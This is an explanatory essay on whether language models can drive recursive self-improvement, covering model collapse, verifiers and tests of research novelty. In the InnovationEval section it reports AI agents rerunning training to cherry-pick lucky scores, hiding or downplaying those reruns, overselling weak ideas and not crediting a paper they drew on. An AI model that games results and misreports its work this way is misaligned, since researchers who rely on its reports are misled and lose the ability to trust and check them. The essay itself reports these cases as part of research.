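# Recursive self-improvement of large language models: the standard objections and how they bear on a well-funded automated research loop

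## The research loop and the four objections to it

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved systems are better at making the next improvement. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, later treated the argument as a question about returns, meaning how much intelligence a system gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself. Good's paragraph gives a reason to think that a capable enough machine could design its successor, but no estimate of how hard that successor would be to design or whether the next improvement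 would be smaller.

In the sceptical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is. This is a fair question for a large language model. Everything the model has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code. The old picture of a program that inspects and improves its own code therefore fits badly, and recent definitions drop it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a purely structural sense, to mean that the process feeds back into itself, regardless of who or what does the rewriting. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines the "self" as the whole research system that produces the next model, including human researchers.

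### One turn of the loop

The research loop is the cycle of proposing a change, implementing it, testing it, keeping or dropping it, and building the next model with the changes that were kept. Most changes are modest, such as a new learning-rate schedule.

Training adjusts a model's weights a little at a time to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment, and the schedule sets how that size changes over the run. Large adjustments make fast progress early but leave the weights fluctuating at the end, so most schedules shrink the adjustments as training goes on.

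In 2024 Aaron Defazio and colleagues proposed training without shrinking the steps. In their method, *z* is the weights that the optimiser moves, and *x* is the running average of all the *z*'s so far. The program computes each new gradient (the direction in which to adjust) at a blend of the two, *y* = (1 − β)*z* + β*x*, with β usually around 0.9. The averaging smooths out the bouncing that smaller steps would have damped. The code is a few lines of arithmetic, but every evaluation has to switch from *y* to *x*, because *y* is no longer the best available model. If a programmer misses this, the program runs without errors but gives a misleadingly bad score.

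In early experiments on small models, momentum (a standard ingredient that carries part of each step over into the next) brought no benefit, so the team removed it, which saved some memory. Their older chips could also handle only small batches, a batch being the text the model processes in one step. Defazio (2026), in *ScheduleFree+*, later tested the method with larger batches. On a model with 120 million parameters, performance dropped sharply at 2 million tokens per batch (a token is a word or a piece of one), while a standard optimiser with an ordinary schedule held up until 4 million. Restoring momentum fixed the problem. Its removal had been a false positive, a change that passes the tests although it is no improvement, and repeating the small-batch test a hundred times would not have exposed it.

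With this and several other fixes, a 500-million-parameter model reached the same loss in 31% less training time. An improvement in method that gives the same result for less computing power is called a compute multiplier, and this one is about 1.45. The run was very long, at 1,000 tokens per parameter. Defazio saw no advantage in final loss on runs of 20 to 100 tokens per parameter.

Half a billion parameters is still small, and a developer would want to test the result at several larger sizes before relying on it for a major training run. Findings from small models do not always hold for larger ones. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) found that under the standard set-up, the best learning rate for a small trial model was wrong for wider ones, though a special way of parametrising the network kept the best rate the same up to about 30 billion parameters. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably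 Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that slight changes to the learning rate in small runs produced inconsistent results about which training data worked best.

Adoption is the last step, and it depends on more than the loss. The warmup-stable-decay schedule, an older rival to Defazio's method, holds the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), large projects adopted it because it lets them start the final phase whenever they like, which matters when the constant phase lasts weeks or months. Once a change like this is adopted, it adds to effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by all the compute multipliers found so far. A company that doubles its training compute and gains a multiplier of 1.45 has 2.9 times the effective compute it had before.

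Humans did all of the work in this example, and the repair came about two years after the proposal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a fuller list of what the company's researchers do between an idea and a core training run, including writing the evaluations, building infrastructure for tests at scale and catching bugs or unsafe behaviour during training. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the whole loop. OpenAI also sorts research work by a taxonomy from the research group Epoch AI, in which the first phase is deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. These decisions require research taste, the judgement about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

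A research loop can be partly automated without being recursive. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes how Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, let a coding agent work for two days on improving the training of a small language model. An agent is a model in a scaffold that takes many steps towards a goal, and the scaffold is the ordinary program that calls the model repeatedly and gives it tools, memory and instructions. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes worth keeping, which together cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. But the agent was working on a different and much weaker model than itself, so it was no better a researcher at the end than at the start.

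### What the loop changes, and who checks the change

A loop of this kind can alter the scaffold, the weights or the training method. The differences in cost and staying power are large.

Scaffold changes require few resources and take effect at once. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, mentions a system called ELITE that revised its own tools and memory and went from 60.0% to 85.6% on a hard programming benchmark with no change to the underlying model. Changing the weights means training the model further or, in a few experiments, editing them directly. In one such experiment, a model with 27 billion parameters gained 6.6 percentage points on unseen mathematics problems and kept improving for eight rounds, while smaller models either did not benefit or were damaged. A change to the training method, such as the learning-rate schedule, takes the longest to help because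 somebody has to train a new model with it, but every successor can then inherit it.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers along similar lines and also by who validates the improvement. At one end, a person reviews each change. In the middle, an automatic signal scores the changes while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. At the other end, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. Nearly all the work surveyed falls in the middle. The survey also distinguishes improving a system against a fixed outside check from letting the system rewrite the criteria for "better" as well, and nearly all the work is of the first, safer kind. A fixed check is often a verifier, which here means any check, such as a test suite or a measured loss, that scores an output without relying on the model's own assessment.

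One case in the survey comes close to full autonomy. A system ran the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model (the stage that follows the initial training on text) for four rounds over several weeks with no human involved. It chose the data and recipe changes, launched the runs and decided what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87. Partway through, candidates were setting records on the system's internal measure while the external score did not improve, and the system began to count a high internal score against a candidate. People had still set the objective and the space of things to try.

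Autonomy also varies from task to task within one project. For *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, nine of the developers rated how independently AI had handled 11 kinds of work, on a scale of one to five. Running experiments and deployment reached level 4, where the AI plans and iterates within goals that humans set. Designing model architectures and learning algorithms was at level 2. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* points out that highly autonomous work can contribute very little if its outputs fail evaluation or never make it into a successor.

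### Four objections from 2023

The usual reasons for doubting that language models could drive such a loop predate all of these systems. Nathan Helm-Burger collected them, with a short reply to each, in *Will GPT-5 be able to self-improve?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong from spring 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model.

The first objection is that language models produce nothing new and only interpolate between existing ideas using memorised statistical patterns. If so, the loop fails at the proposal step. Helm-Burger partly agrees, but an interpolation can still be a testable hypothesis, and he thinks there is enough published research and open-source code to remix for the first few cycles, after which a better model might have better ideas. The learning-rate example mildly supports his view. Averaging the weights is an old idea in optimisation theory, and it worked here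 because the gradient was computed at a blend of the average and the latest weights, though it took specialists to find that combination.

Another objection is that improvements to language models are too hard to find, since many people have tried and failed. Even a fast loop makes no progress if every candidate improvement fails testing. Helm-Burger answers that small gains add up, so nobody needs a breakthrough, and cites an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that many small improvements lay between GPT-3 and GPT-4. This evidence is thin because it shows only that skilled staff found many small gains, not how many remain or whether a model could find them.

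The third objection, about unreliable code, concerns the implementation step. Helm-Burger estimated that GPT-4 succeeded on about 95% of common problems, of the sort that beginners' tutorials cover, and about 5% of novel problems where his own internet searches had already failed. He guessed that 0.1% of its code suggestions would be good enough to add up to a cycle of self-improvement. The first two figures are one user's impressions. The third is a guess about something different, since code can run perfectly without improving anything. He thought 0.1% would be enough if the developer automated the process and could pay to test millions of candidates, mostly in parallel.

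The last objection is that language models lack the agency to start a project like this by themselves. The difficulty lies between steps, where somebody has to notice what happened and decide what to do about it. Helm-Burger agrees, and says he has in mind a large, well-funded effort by a model's owners, with a lot of human engineering to get it started. Ordinary software would run prompts over every relevant paper and code repository, ask the model for code, check that it runs, feed errors back for debugging, and use the working code to train toy models. Promising changes would move up to medium-sized tests and then to large ones. Further prompts would try to improve the prompts and the filters. The model would need very little initiative, because the software would move the work from each step to the next.

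For the same reason, Helm-Burger put almost no weight on the failure of AutoGPT and BabyAGI, hobbyist scaffolds from that spring that called GPT-4 in a loop and had made no visible progress. One commenter objected that if their failure was not evidence against self-improvement, their success could not have been evidence for it. Helm-Burger accepted the logic but said the failure was only infinitesimal evidence, because he had never expected a crude outside attempt to work.

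Other commenters raised what looks like the central problem. They asked how much compute a million tests would take, and whether even slightly imperfect tests would keep mostly false positives if only one candidate in a thousand was any good. Helm-Burger replied that he expected strong improvements, obvious in a model of 100,000 parameters and still clear at each tenfold increase in size. He granted that recursive self-improvement would probably not take off if the gains were so subtle that only a full multimillion-dollar training run could reveal them. Defazio's method doesn't fit neatly into either case, because its flaw showed only at large batch sizes and its benefit only on very long runs. Helm-Burger later grew less optimistic about how much compute would be needed. In comments on his prediction market, *Will GPT-5 be capable of recursive self-improvement?*, he had first expected signs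 of a trend to appear for less than a tenth of a percent of extra compute. By the end of 2023 he thought that a gain as large as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take 50% to 100% of the original training compute.

### What a developer has that a user lacks

Much of his case depends on who runs the loop. Someone who uses a model through a company's paid interface can change the scaffold and little else. The developer has the weights and can copy them, train them further and compare the altered versions. It also has the training code, which sets things like the learning-rate schedule. A user might well think of a better schedule but can't use it to train the next model, and so can't complete the last step of the loop.

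Records of failed runs are a less obvious asset. Published research over-represents positive results, and Chen and colleagues discuss the worry that AI systems trained on it will inherit the bias when they generate hypotheses. A developer's logs also include the failures. In one experiment in the survey, however, records of earlier failures sped agents up but sometimes kept a capable agent from trying approaches beyond those in the previous run.

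A developer can also scale up the loop by running thousands of agents in parallel, if it has enough hardware. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, and its median researcher's model use would have cost more than $600 a day at public prices. Agents that run experiments also need experiment compute, which is the computing power used to test research ideas rather than to train the final model or serve users. OpenAI calls compute a gating factor that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Helm-Burger's budget in 2023 was "millions of dollars", which is modest for these companies.

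### Helping, running, accelerating

Arguments about recursive self-improvement often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that AI helps research, that AI runs research, and that AI research accelerates without limit.

Evidence for the first is a measured speed-up, usually called researcher uplift, which is how many times faster a researcher works with AI than without it. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A model's time horizon is the length, in skilled-human working time, of tasks that it completes half the time. Neither a high uplift nor a long time horizon shows that AI runs research, because AI systems would also have to choose the questions and judge the answers. People still do both at OpenAI. Anthropic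 says "We are not there yet" of a model that designs its own successor, and describes the same division of labour, in its mid-2026 essay *When AI builds itself*.

The third claim depends on a premise about returns that is missing from Good's paragraph. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts a distinction between weak self-improvement, which optimises within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns, and strong self-improvement, in which a system gets better at improving itself. It finds no deployed system that has convincingly achieved strong self-improvement. Wen (2026), in a separate survey also titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, is a little more positive and finds that systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings. However, Wen finds that nobody has established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

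The claims also do not follow a strict order. An AI that only helps researchers can still close the loop in the broad sense, if it speeds up the people who build a better helper. Anthropic argues that gains would compound this way even if its models never acquired good research taste. So the objections about novelty and agency are a serious problem for the claim that AI runs research, but less of a problem for the claim that gains from AI-assisted research compound. Answering all four objections would still not show that progress accelerates. Helm-Burger was about 95% confident that his well-funded version would work for at least a few rounds of improvement, but he wrote that it was unclear whether progress would then taper off or speed up.

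## Whether a model can learn anything new from its own output

The novelty objection has a mathematical version that does not depend on what counts as a new idea. Suppose a model writes text, its successor trains only on that text, and the cycle repeats. All of the first model's information about the world came from its training data, and its output carries at most that much. The successor therefore can't have more information about the world than its predecessor, and usually has less, because any finite sample of text leaves something out. Researchers call this decline model collapse. If all self-improvement worked this way, no amount of funding would overcome the limit on what the successor can learn.

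### Collapse in a toy case

Repeatedly fitting a normal distribution to its own samples is enough to show the effect. We draw 100 samples from a normal distribution and fit a new normal distribution to them by computing their mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean). We then discard the samples, draw 100 new ones from the fitted distribution, and repeat.

The fitted variance tends to come out too small, because samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one. With *n* samples, the expected variance after each generation is

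E[σ²ₜ₊₁] = (1 − 1/*n*) σ²ₜ

With 100 samples, the average variance shrinks by 1% a generation, and about 37% of it remains after 100 generations (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A typical run ends at about 13%, because a few runs that keep much more variance pull the average up. The textbook correction, dividing by 99 instead of 100 when estimating the variance, keeps the average constant, but the typical run still falls to about 36%. The centre of the curve also drifts. Without the correction, its typical distance from the true mean after 100 generations is about 0.8 of the original standard deviation (the square root of the variance).

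Language models train on far more than 100 samples. With a million samples per generation, the variance would lose only about a ten-thousandth of its value in 100 generations. Rare material is more likely to disappear. If a fact appears in one document in a million and the model writes a million documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it, leaving the next model nothing to learn it from.

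This pattern also appeared in early experiments with real models. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained generative models, including language models, on the output of earlier models, and the rare cases disappeared first. Researchers later studied what happens when the developer keeps the real data. In the toy case, each generation could keep every earlier sample and add 100 new ones from the latest fit. The expected variance would then never fall by more than 2%, however long the process ran, because each new batch would be a smaller part of the total.

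*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) similarly concludes from the wider literature that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but that a high enough proportion of real data keeps them stable. According to *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026), even a small reserve of real data can be enough. But *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress. These findings are compatible because a model can be stable, in the sense that it doesn't get worse without limit, while raw synthetic text still limits how much it improves.

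### Zenil's argument and its exception

In *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, Zenil (2026) used this kind of result to argue against an intelligence explosion. Let *P* be the true distribution of the data, *Q*ₜ the distribution of the model's output at round *t*, and αₜ the share of the training signal that comes from outside. The next model trains on the mixture αₜ*P* + (1 − αₜ)*Q*ₜ and matches it as closely as it can. In the paper's first version, Zenil concluded that if αₜ shrinks towards zero, the model loses diversity and drifts, much as the bell curve did.

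That version also used the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. If the next model depends on the world only through the current one, then

I(*P*; *Q*ₜ₊₁) ≤ I(*P*; *Q*ₜ)

where I measures how much information one thing carries about another. The last step was about autonomy. Zenil argued that believers in an intelligence explosion expect AI systems to need less and less outside input, which would drive αₜ to zero.

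The claims in a revised version of the paper are more careful. Given unlimited samples, a model that trains on its own output reproduces itself, neither declining nor improving. Finite sampling multiplies expected diversity by 1 − 1/*N* per round, as in the toy case. Outside data can still correct the model even if its share shrinks each round. If that share is αₜ in round *t*, and the model can match any mixture exactly, each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − αₜ. The outcome therefore depends on how much correction accumulates over all the rounds. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error after *T* rounds is 1/(*T* + 1) of the original and approaches zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half of the original.

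Both versions make an exception for systems that receive a signal from outside the model, which Zenil defines as one whose correctness does not depend on the model's current distribution. Fresh human data, simulator results, feedback from an environment and the judgments of an external verifier all qualify. The revised version also stops equating autonomy with collapse, since an AI system could work without people and still gather evidence.

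Even in a closed loop, the lack of new information restricts a model less than it seems to. A theorem contains no information beyond its axioms, yet finding one can take mathematicians years. The revised paper illustrates this with 48 hidden rules, each of which generates a string of bits. A small neural network trained on the first 16 bits predicted 54% of the next 64 correctly, barely better than guessing. A program that searched a large set of candidate rules and averaged the predictions of those that fitted the same 16 bits got 75%. The program had the advantage that its set included the right rule.

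Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, reports a related gain in language models. Given a fixed stock of human text, a model improved its own pretraining by generating synthetic text, without a stronger teacher model. Ordinary training had presumably left some of the information in the human text unused.

### What a verifier adds

A verifier gives the next model information that doesn't come from the current model. Suppose a model solves a family of problems by one of three methods. It uses method A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and these methods give the right answer in 10%, 40% and 90% of cases, respectively. The model attempts 1,000 problems, and a verifier checks the final answers. Method A produces 60 correct solutions, B 120 and C 90, for a total of 270. The developer trains the model on only these 270 solutions, and it then uses the three methods in the same proportions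 as they appear there. Method C's share rises from a tenth to a third, and the success rate on new problems rises from 27% to 50%.

| Round | Method A | Method B | Method C | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 27% |
| 2 | 22% | 44% | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 4% | 36% | 60% | 69% |
| 4 | 1% | 21% | 79% | 79% |

If the model had trained on all 1,000 attempts, the proportions and the success rate would have stayed the same on average. The model wrote all 270 solutions itself, so the improvement comes entirely from choosing which attempts to keep. The new distribution is proportional to *Q*(*x*)*v*(*x*), where *v*(*x*) is the probability that output *x* passes the check. The data-processing inequality no longer limits the result to the information in the current model, because *v* depends on facts about the problems that did not come through the model.

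But a yes-or-no verdict carries little information, at most one bit on average, and about 0.84 bits when 27% of attempts pass. When one attempt in a thousand passes, it carries only about 0.01 bits, so filtering is a slow way for a model to learn to solve problems it almost never solves.

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2024) tested self-training with and without a verifier on models that do arithmetic. Without a verifier, a model trained on 10 million synthetic examples, 50 times as many as its generator had trained on, did worse than the generator. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model overtook its generator when the verifier's quality reached around 0.6, on a scale from 0.5 (random selection) to 1 (perfect). This result counts against Zenil's argument, in the first version of his paper, that verifiers make self-training work only where the check is perfect,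 as in board games.

Zenil's revised paper compares two loops over 14 rounds, using the same hidden rules. Each loop started with eight true bits and added one more per round. Accuracy on the continuation stayed at 54% when the added bit was the system's own prediction, but reached 99% when an outside source supplied the true bit at a random position. Both loops were perfectly consistent with all the evidence they had accepted, so a test of self-consistency would not have shown which one was improving. The task was much easier than most research, because the rules were simple and the outside source never made a mistake.

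### The signals a developer has

An AI company can get outside signals from several places. Running a program shows whether it works and how fast it is. A proof checker accepts or rejects a formal proof, although somebody still has to make sure the formal statement expresses the intended claim. The company can measure the model's loss on human text held back from training. Users supply corrections, ratings and problems that nobody at the company had thought of. The company can also run new experiments, including training runs, and learn things that weren't in any existing data.

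Mixing in human text prevents decay by pulling the model back towards the distribution of human text, but it gives no particular reason to expect anything better than human text. A speed test, by contrast, can favour a program that no person has ever written.

Chen and colleagues rank improvement signals by strength, from formal verifiers at the top to a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom, and find that the self-improvement demonstrated so far follows the same order. Without external feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make their answers worse. In a study of literary translation with nine models, revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and improved faithfulness to the original less consistently.

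A second model may not be a very independent judge either. Zenil measured how 26 models continued simple digit sequences and found that models from the same family departed from the reference predictors in more similar ways than models from different families did. The test was exploratory, but it suggests that a company should be careful about using one of its models to check another.

A developer's control over training helps it avoid collapse. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that the known remedies assume control of the loop, knowledge of which model generated the data, or correct labels. A company that trains on its own models' output controls the loop and can track where the data came from, although correct labels may still be expensive. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a pipeline that adds newly verified examples to all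 the earlier ones and trains each new model from the same original base, so damage to one model's weights does not carry over directly to the next.

### Where verifiers run out

A verifier's errors limit what a model can learn from filtered data. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses this for linear regression, where a learner estimates true coefficients θ*. The verifier has its own approximate coefficients, θ_c, and accepts a data point if it lies close enough to what θ_c predicts. In the early rounds, filtering can remove enough noise to improve the estimate. In the long run, the estimate converges to θ_c, however far that is from θ*. A stricter verifier changes how fast the estimate converges, but not the value it converges to.

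The early gains can still be large. Yi and colleagues trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. By the end, its digits looked about as good as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Retraining on unfiltered output ruined the digits.

Filtering also can't select something that the model never produces. In the example with three methods, the success rate levels off near 90% because method C is right 90% of the time. If there were a perfect method D that the model never tried, its probability would stay at zero. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) proves more generally that a system can reach only the valid results to which its generator gives some probability, and that human guidance can widen this set. Language models typically give almost any string a tiny probability, so the practical barrier is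 how long the developer would have to wait. A hint from a researcher or a surprising experimental result can greatly shorten the wait.

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, discuss a harder case, in which there is no verifier because the concepts needed to build one do not exist yet. They use "vocabulary gap" to mean the difficulty of inventing new basic concepts, such as "number" or "entropy", rather than recombining old ones. They define a new concept as useful for a family of tasks if it shortens the solutions by more, in total, than the length of its own definition, and also brings some previously unreachable solutions within the search budget.

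Their verifier gap is the difficulty of judging whether such a concept is worth keeping, when much of its value lies in later work that depends on it. This is different from slow or expensive verification. A drug trial can take years, but researchers know in advance what a successful result would look like. For a concept like entropy, part of the standard came from the theories and experiments it later made possible.

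Cao and Yang find no current system that closes both gaps. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms, searches extensively but uses a fixed verifier. DreamCoder, an earlier research system, adds reusable functions to its own programming library, but people supply the tasks and the evaluator. Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, could revise its own rules for what was worth pursuing, but some rules ended up accumulating credit without doing useful work. As a partial remedy, Cao and Yang suggest stand-in measures that are easy to compute, such as how much a hypothesis compresses the data. The system would recalibrate these measures whenever real outcomes arrive.

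The framework is conceptual, and it doesn't settle how often AI research needs new concepts of this kind. Language model researchers have an unusually general measure in the loss on held-out text, which they can use to evaluate even entirely new ideas. Attention, one of the paper's examples of a concept that changed what people could build, won acceptance in AI partly because it scored well on existing translation benchmarks. Researchers have no comparable measure for questions such as which research programme will matter in three years, and the verifier gap is a real obstacle there.

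### Which loops the argument rules out

Zenil's argument rules out sustained improvement in a loop where a model writes its own training data and trains on it indefinitely with no independent check. A group of models that train only on one another's output has the same problem, because the group receives nothing from outside. The same is true of a model paired with a judge that learns only from the outputs it judges.

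The argument barely applies to a research loop that improves training methods. When an agent proposes a new learning-rate schedule, its output is a few lines of code. The next model trains on data the developer chooses, which may include nothing the agent wrote, and the developer adopts the schedule only if it does better in a training run. If the agent proposes synthetic training data instead, the developer can train one model with it and one without, then compare them on held-out tests.

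In the cases in between, a loop starts with an outside anchor and gradually loses it as AI systems take over writing the benchmarks, reward models and evaluation code. Zenil warns in the revised paper that scores could then keep rising after the abilities they are meant to measure have stopped improving. Something like this happened partway through the four-round post-training run described earlier.

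## Whether a model can produce new research ideas

A verifier can only select from what a model proposes, so the novelty objection depends largely on the proposals themselves. "New" has at least three meanings here, and people arguing about the objection often switch between them.

An output can be new in the sense that it does not appear in the training data. This standard is very easy to meet, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different sequences of 20 tokens, and any training set contains only a minute fraction of them.

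An idea can also be a new combination of known parts, like Defazio's use of weight averaging. A field with 1,000 known techniques has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million triples. Nobody has tried most of these, and most would be useless, so the skill is in picking the few that work.

Finally, a new concept can reorganise a field, as entropy did in physics. Cao and Yang call this closing the vocabulary gap.

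The objection is false in the first sense. It may well be true of current models in the third sense, but that matters much less, because a research loop could run for a long time on combinations. A critic who thinks the loop would fail at the proposal step has to argue that models can't find useful combinations that people have missed. The claim that models "only interpolate" doesn't establish this, because, as Helm-Burger pointed out, an interpolation can still be worth testing.

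### Whether combinations are enough

Anthropic answers the objection by arguing that AI rarely advances through "eureka!" moments. Its examples are the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Ideas this large arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Anthropic thinks its models now excel at that kind of work. Twenty changes that each save 5% on compute would together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 2.8, if they don't interfere with one another.

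But a few large steps can produce most of the gain, even if most steps are small. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the move from recurrent networks to the Transformer accounted for the majority of the training-efficiency gains they could explain between 2012 and 2023, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. If that is right, a loop that only combines known parts would still improve models, but it might exhaust the gains from the current design and then have to wait for a person to think of the next one.

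The Transformer also shows that it can be hard to tell a combination of existing ideas from a new concept. Attention, residual connections and layer normalisation all existed before 2017, when "Attention Is All You Need" combined them and left out the recurrence that most researchers had thought necessary. The Transformer became a new concept largely through what other people then built with it. So a system that is good at combining ideas might occasionally produce a new concept that neither the system nor anyone else identifies as one at the time.

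### A test of invention

Epoch AI's InnovationEval directly tests the second kind of novelty. The agent has to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the model has never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The first version uses the paper that introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method.

Much post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem and a program scores the attempt. A common method called GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each score with the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25. Every token in a correct attempt gets a training signal of +0.75, which makes it more likely, and every token in a wrong attempt gets −0.25, which makes it less likely (many versions rescale these numbers). The correct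 lines of a failed program get the same signal as the line with the bug. If all eight attempts fail, the signal is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

SDPO uses the model as its own teacher. After a failed attempt, the training program shows the model feedback, such as an error message, and computes the probability the model now assigns to each token of the original attempt. Suppose the model gave a faulty comparison sign a probability of 0.6 when it wrote the code, but gives it only 0.1 with the error message in view. Training moves the 0.6 towards 0.1 and mostly leaves the correct lines alone. *On-Policy Self-Distillation for RL* (Zhoutong, 2026) describes this as turning a sparse reward into guidance for each token, and discusses two closely related methods. Training one model to match another's predictions was already a standard technique, so SDPO is a clever combination of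 known parts, and the agents did not have to invent a fundamentally new concept like entropy.

Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. The agents had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and keep going until they succeeded or gave up. Epoch measured each agent's gain over the existing method as a share of the gain made by SDPO, the human method. If the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, for example, an agent that reached 51.5 would get 15%.

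On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the gain. However, its method made training much slower, and Sol seems to have copied it from earlier methods it already knew. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, Sol's share fell to 15%. The full report (Owen, 2026) gives only 2% for Fable 5.

Both agents also exploited random noise. Two training runs with the same settings end with slightly different scores, so an agent can rerun a useless method several times and report the best result. If scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will look about 1.5 points better than the average. The transcripts show both models recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only briefly and for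 some of the metrics, while Sol's left them out.

The agents also oversold their ideas in the write-ups. They explained in detail mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work that their methods drew on. Owen and Bye could not tell how far this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. A company that trusted the write-ups would have adopted one useless change and overrated another. Somebody therefore has to check every result, which uses up some of the time the agents were supposed to save.

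### Failing with the answer in hand

While Epoch was finishing the study, companies released newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model, with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its account of the work, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments had negative results, and the change it presented as its main novelty contributed little to its score. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

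A successful project needs a good idea and good execution. Giving an agent the paper removes the need to invent the method, so the remaining shortfall has to come from implementing it, tuning it or interpreting early results. Fable 5.1 shows this most clearly, because it dropped SDPO after discouraging experiments. If an agent had invented SDPO itself and seen the same results, it might have dropped the idea too, and Epoch would have recorded a failure to innovate. The scores of 15% and 2% therefore don't measure originality alone. The models may still lack originality, since Sol's best method relied so heavily on earlier ones.

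Agents can do much better at post-training when they aren't asked for a new method. In *Athanor* (2026), a team of four agents tried to train a raw 4-billion-parameter model as well as they could using public data. After 104 hours, their model averaged 66.1 on the evaluations, compared with 66.4 for the vendor's release. The agents chose the data and modified the training algorithms themselves, but a purpose-built system managed their jobs, evaluations and research records. Similar infrastructure might also have improved the InnovationEval scores.

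One paper is also limited evidence. SDPO is a method that worked, and Epoch did not test how many human researchers would find anything as good with the same code and 3,000 GPU-hours. Most probably would not. The test will also stop measuring invention once new models are trained on the paper. Owen and Bye plan to repeat it with other methods, and stress that recent models score far better than those from a year ago.

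Tests with more papers give similar results, though for older models. *ResearchGym* (2026) withholds the central method of several papers from 2025. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) gives an agent only the broad question from a published machine-learning study and checks whether it reaches the same findings. Even the strongest agents, using models such as GPT-5, scored below 50 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed findings and false ones. The same agent's score also varied widely between runs, so any single attempt is weak evidence of what an agent can do.

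### Evidence from mathematics

GPT-5.6 Sol, which managed 15% of SDPO's gain, also solved the cycle double cover conjecture, as OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The conjecture is about networks of points connected by edges. It says that if removing any single edge never cuts the network into more pieces, there is a collection of closed loops that together use every edge exactly twice. On a cube, the outlines of the six faces do this, because every edge borders two faces. The hard cases are networks that can't be drawn on a flat sheet without edges crossing, and mathematicians had been stuck on the conjecture since the 1970s.

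No proof was available for the model to memorise, so the result is new in the first sense, and it is plainly useful. But the proof may not contain a new concept. A proof can settle a famous question by combining standard tools in a clever way, and other mathematicians may need years to find out whether anything in it is useful elsewhere.

Language models have helped find mathematical constructions that were new to experts, although people chose the problems and decided how to score the answers. In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch used a language model to write programs for the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from a certain grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions it found 512 points, where the best known answer had been 496. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician who worked on the project, said he learned something from the programs because they showed how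 the solution was built instead of just listing the points. AlphaEvolve later found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard recursive method from 1969.

These results refute the claim that language models can't produce anything new and useful. They also make it less likely that Sol did poorly on InnovationEval because of a general lack of originality. A more likely explanation is that machine learning gives an inventor much worse feedback than mathematics does.

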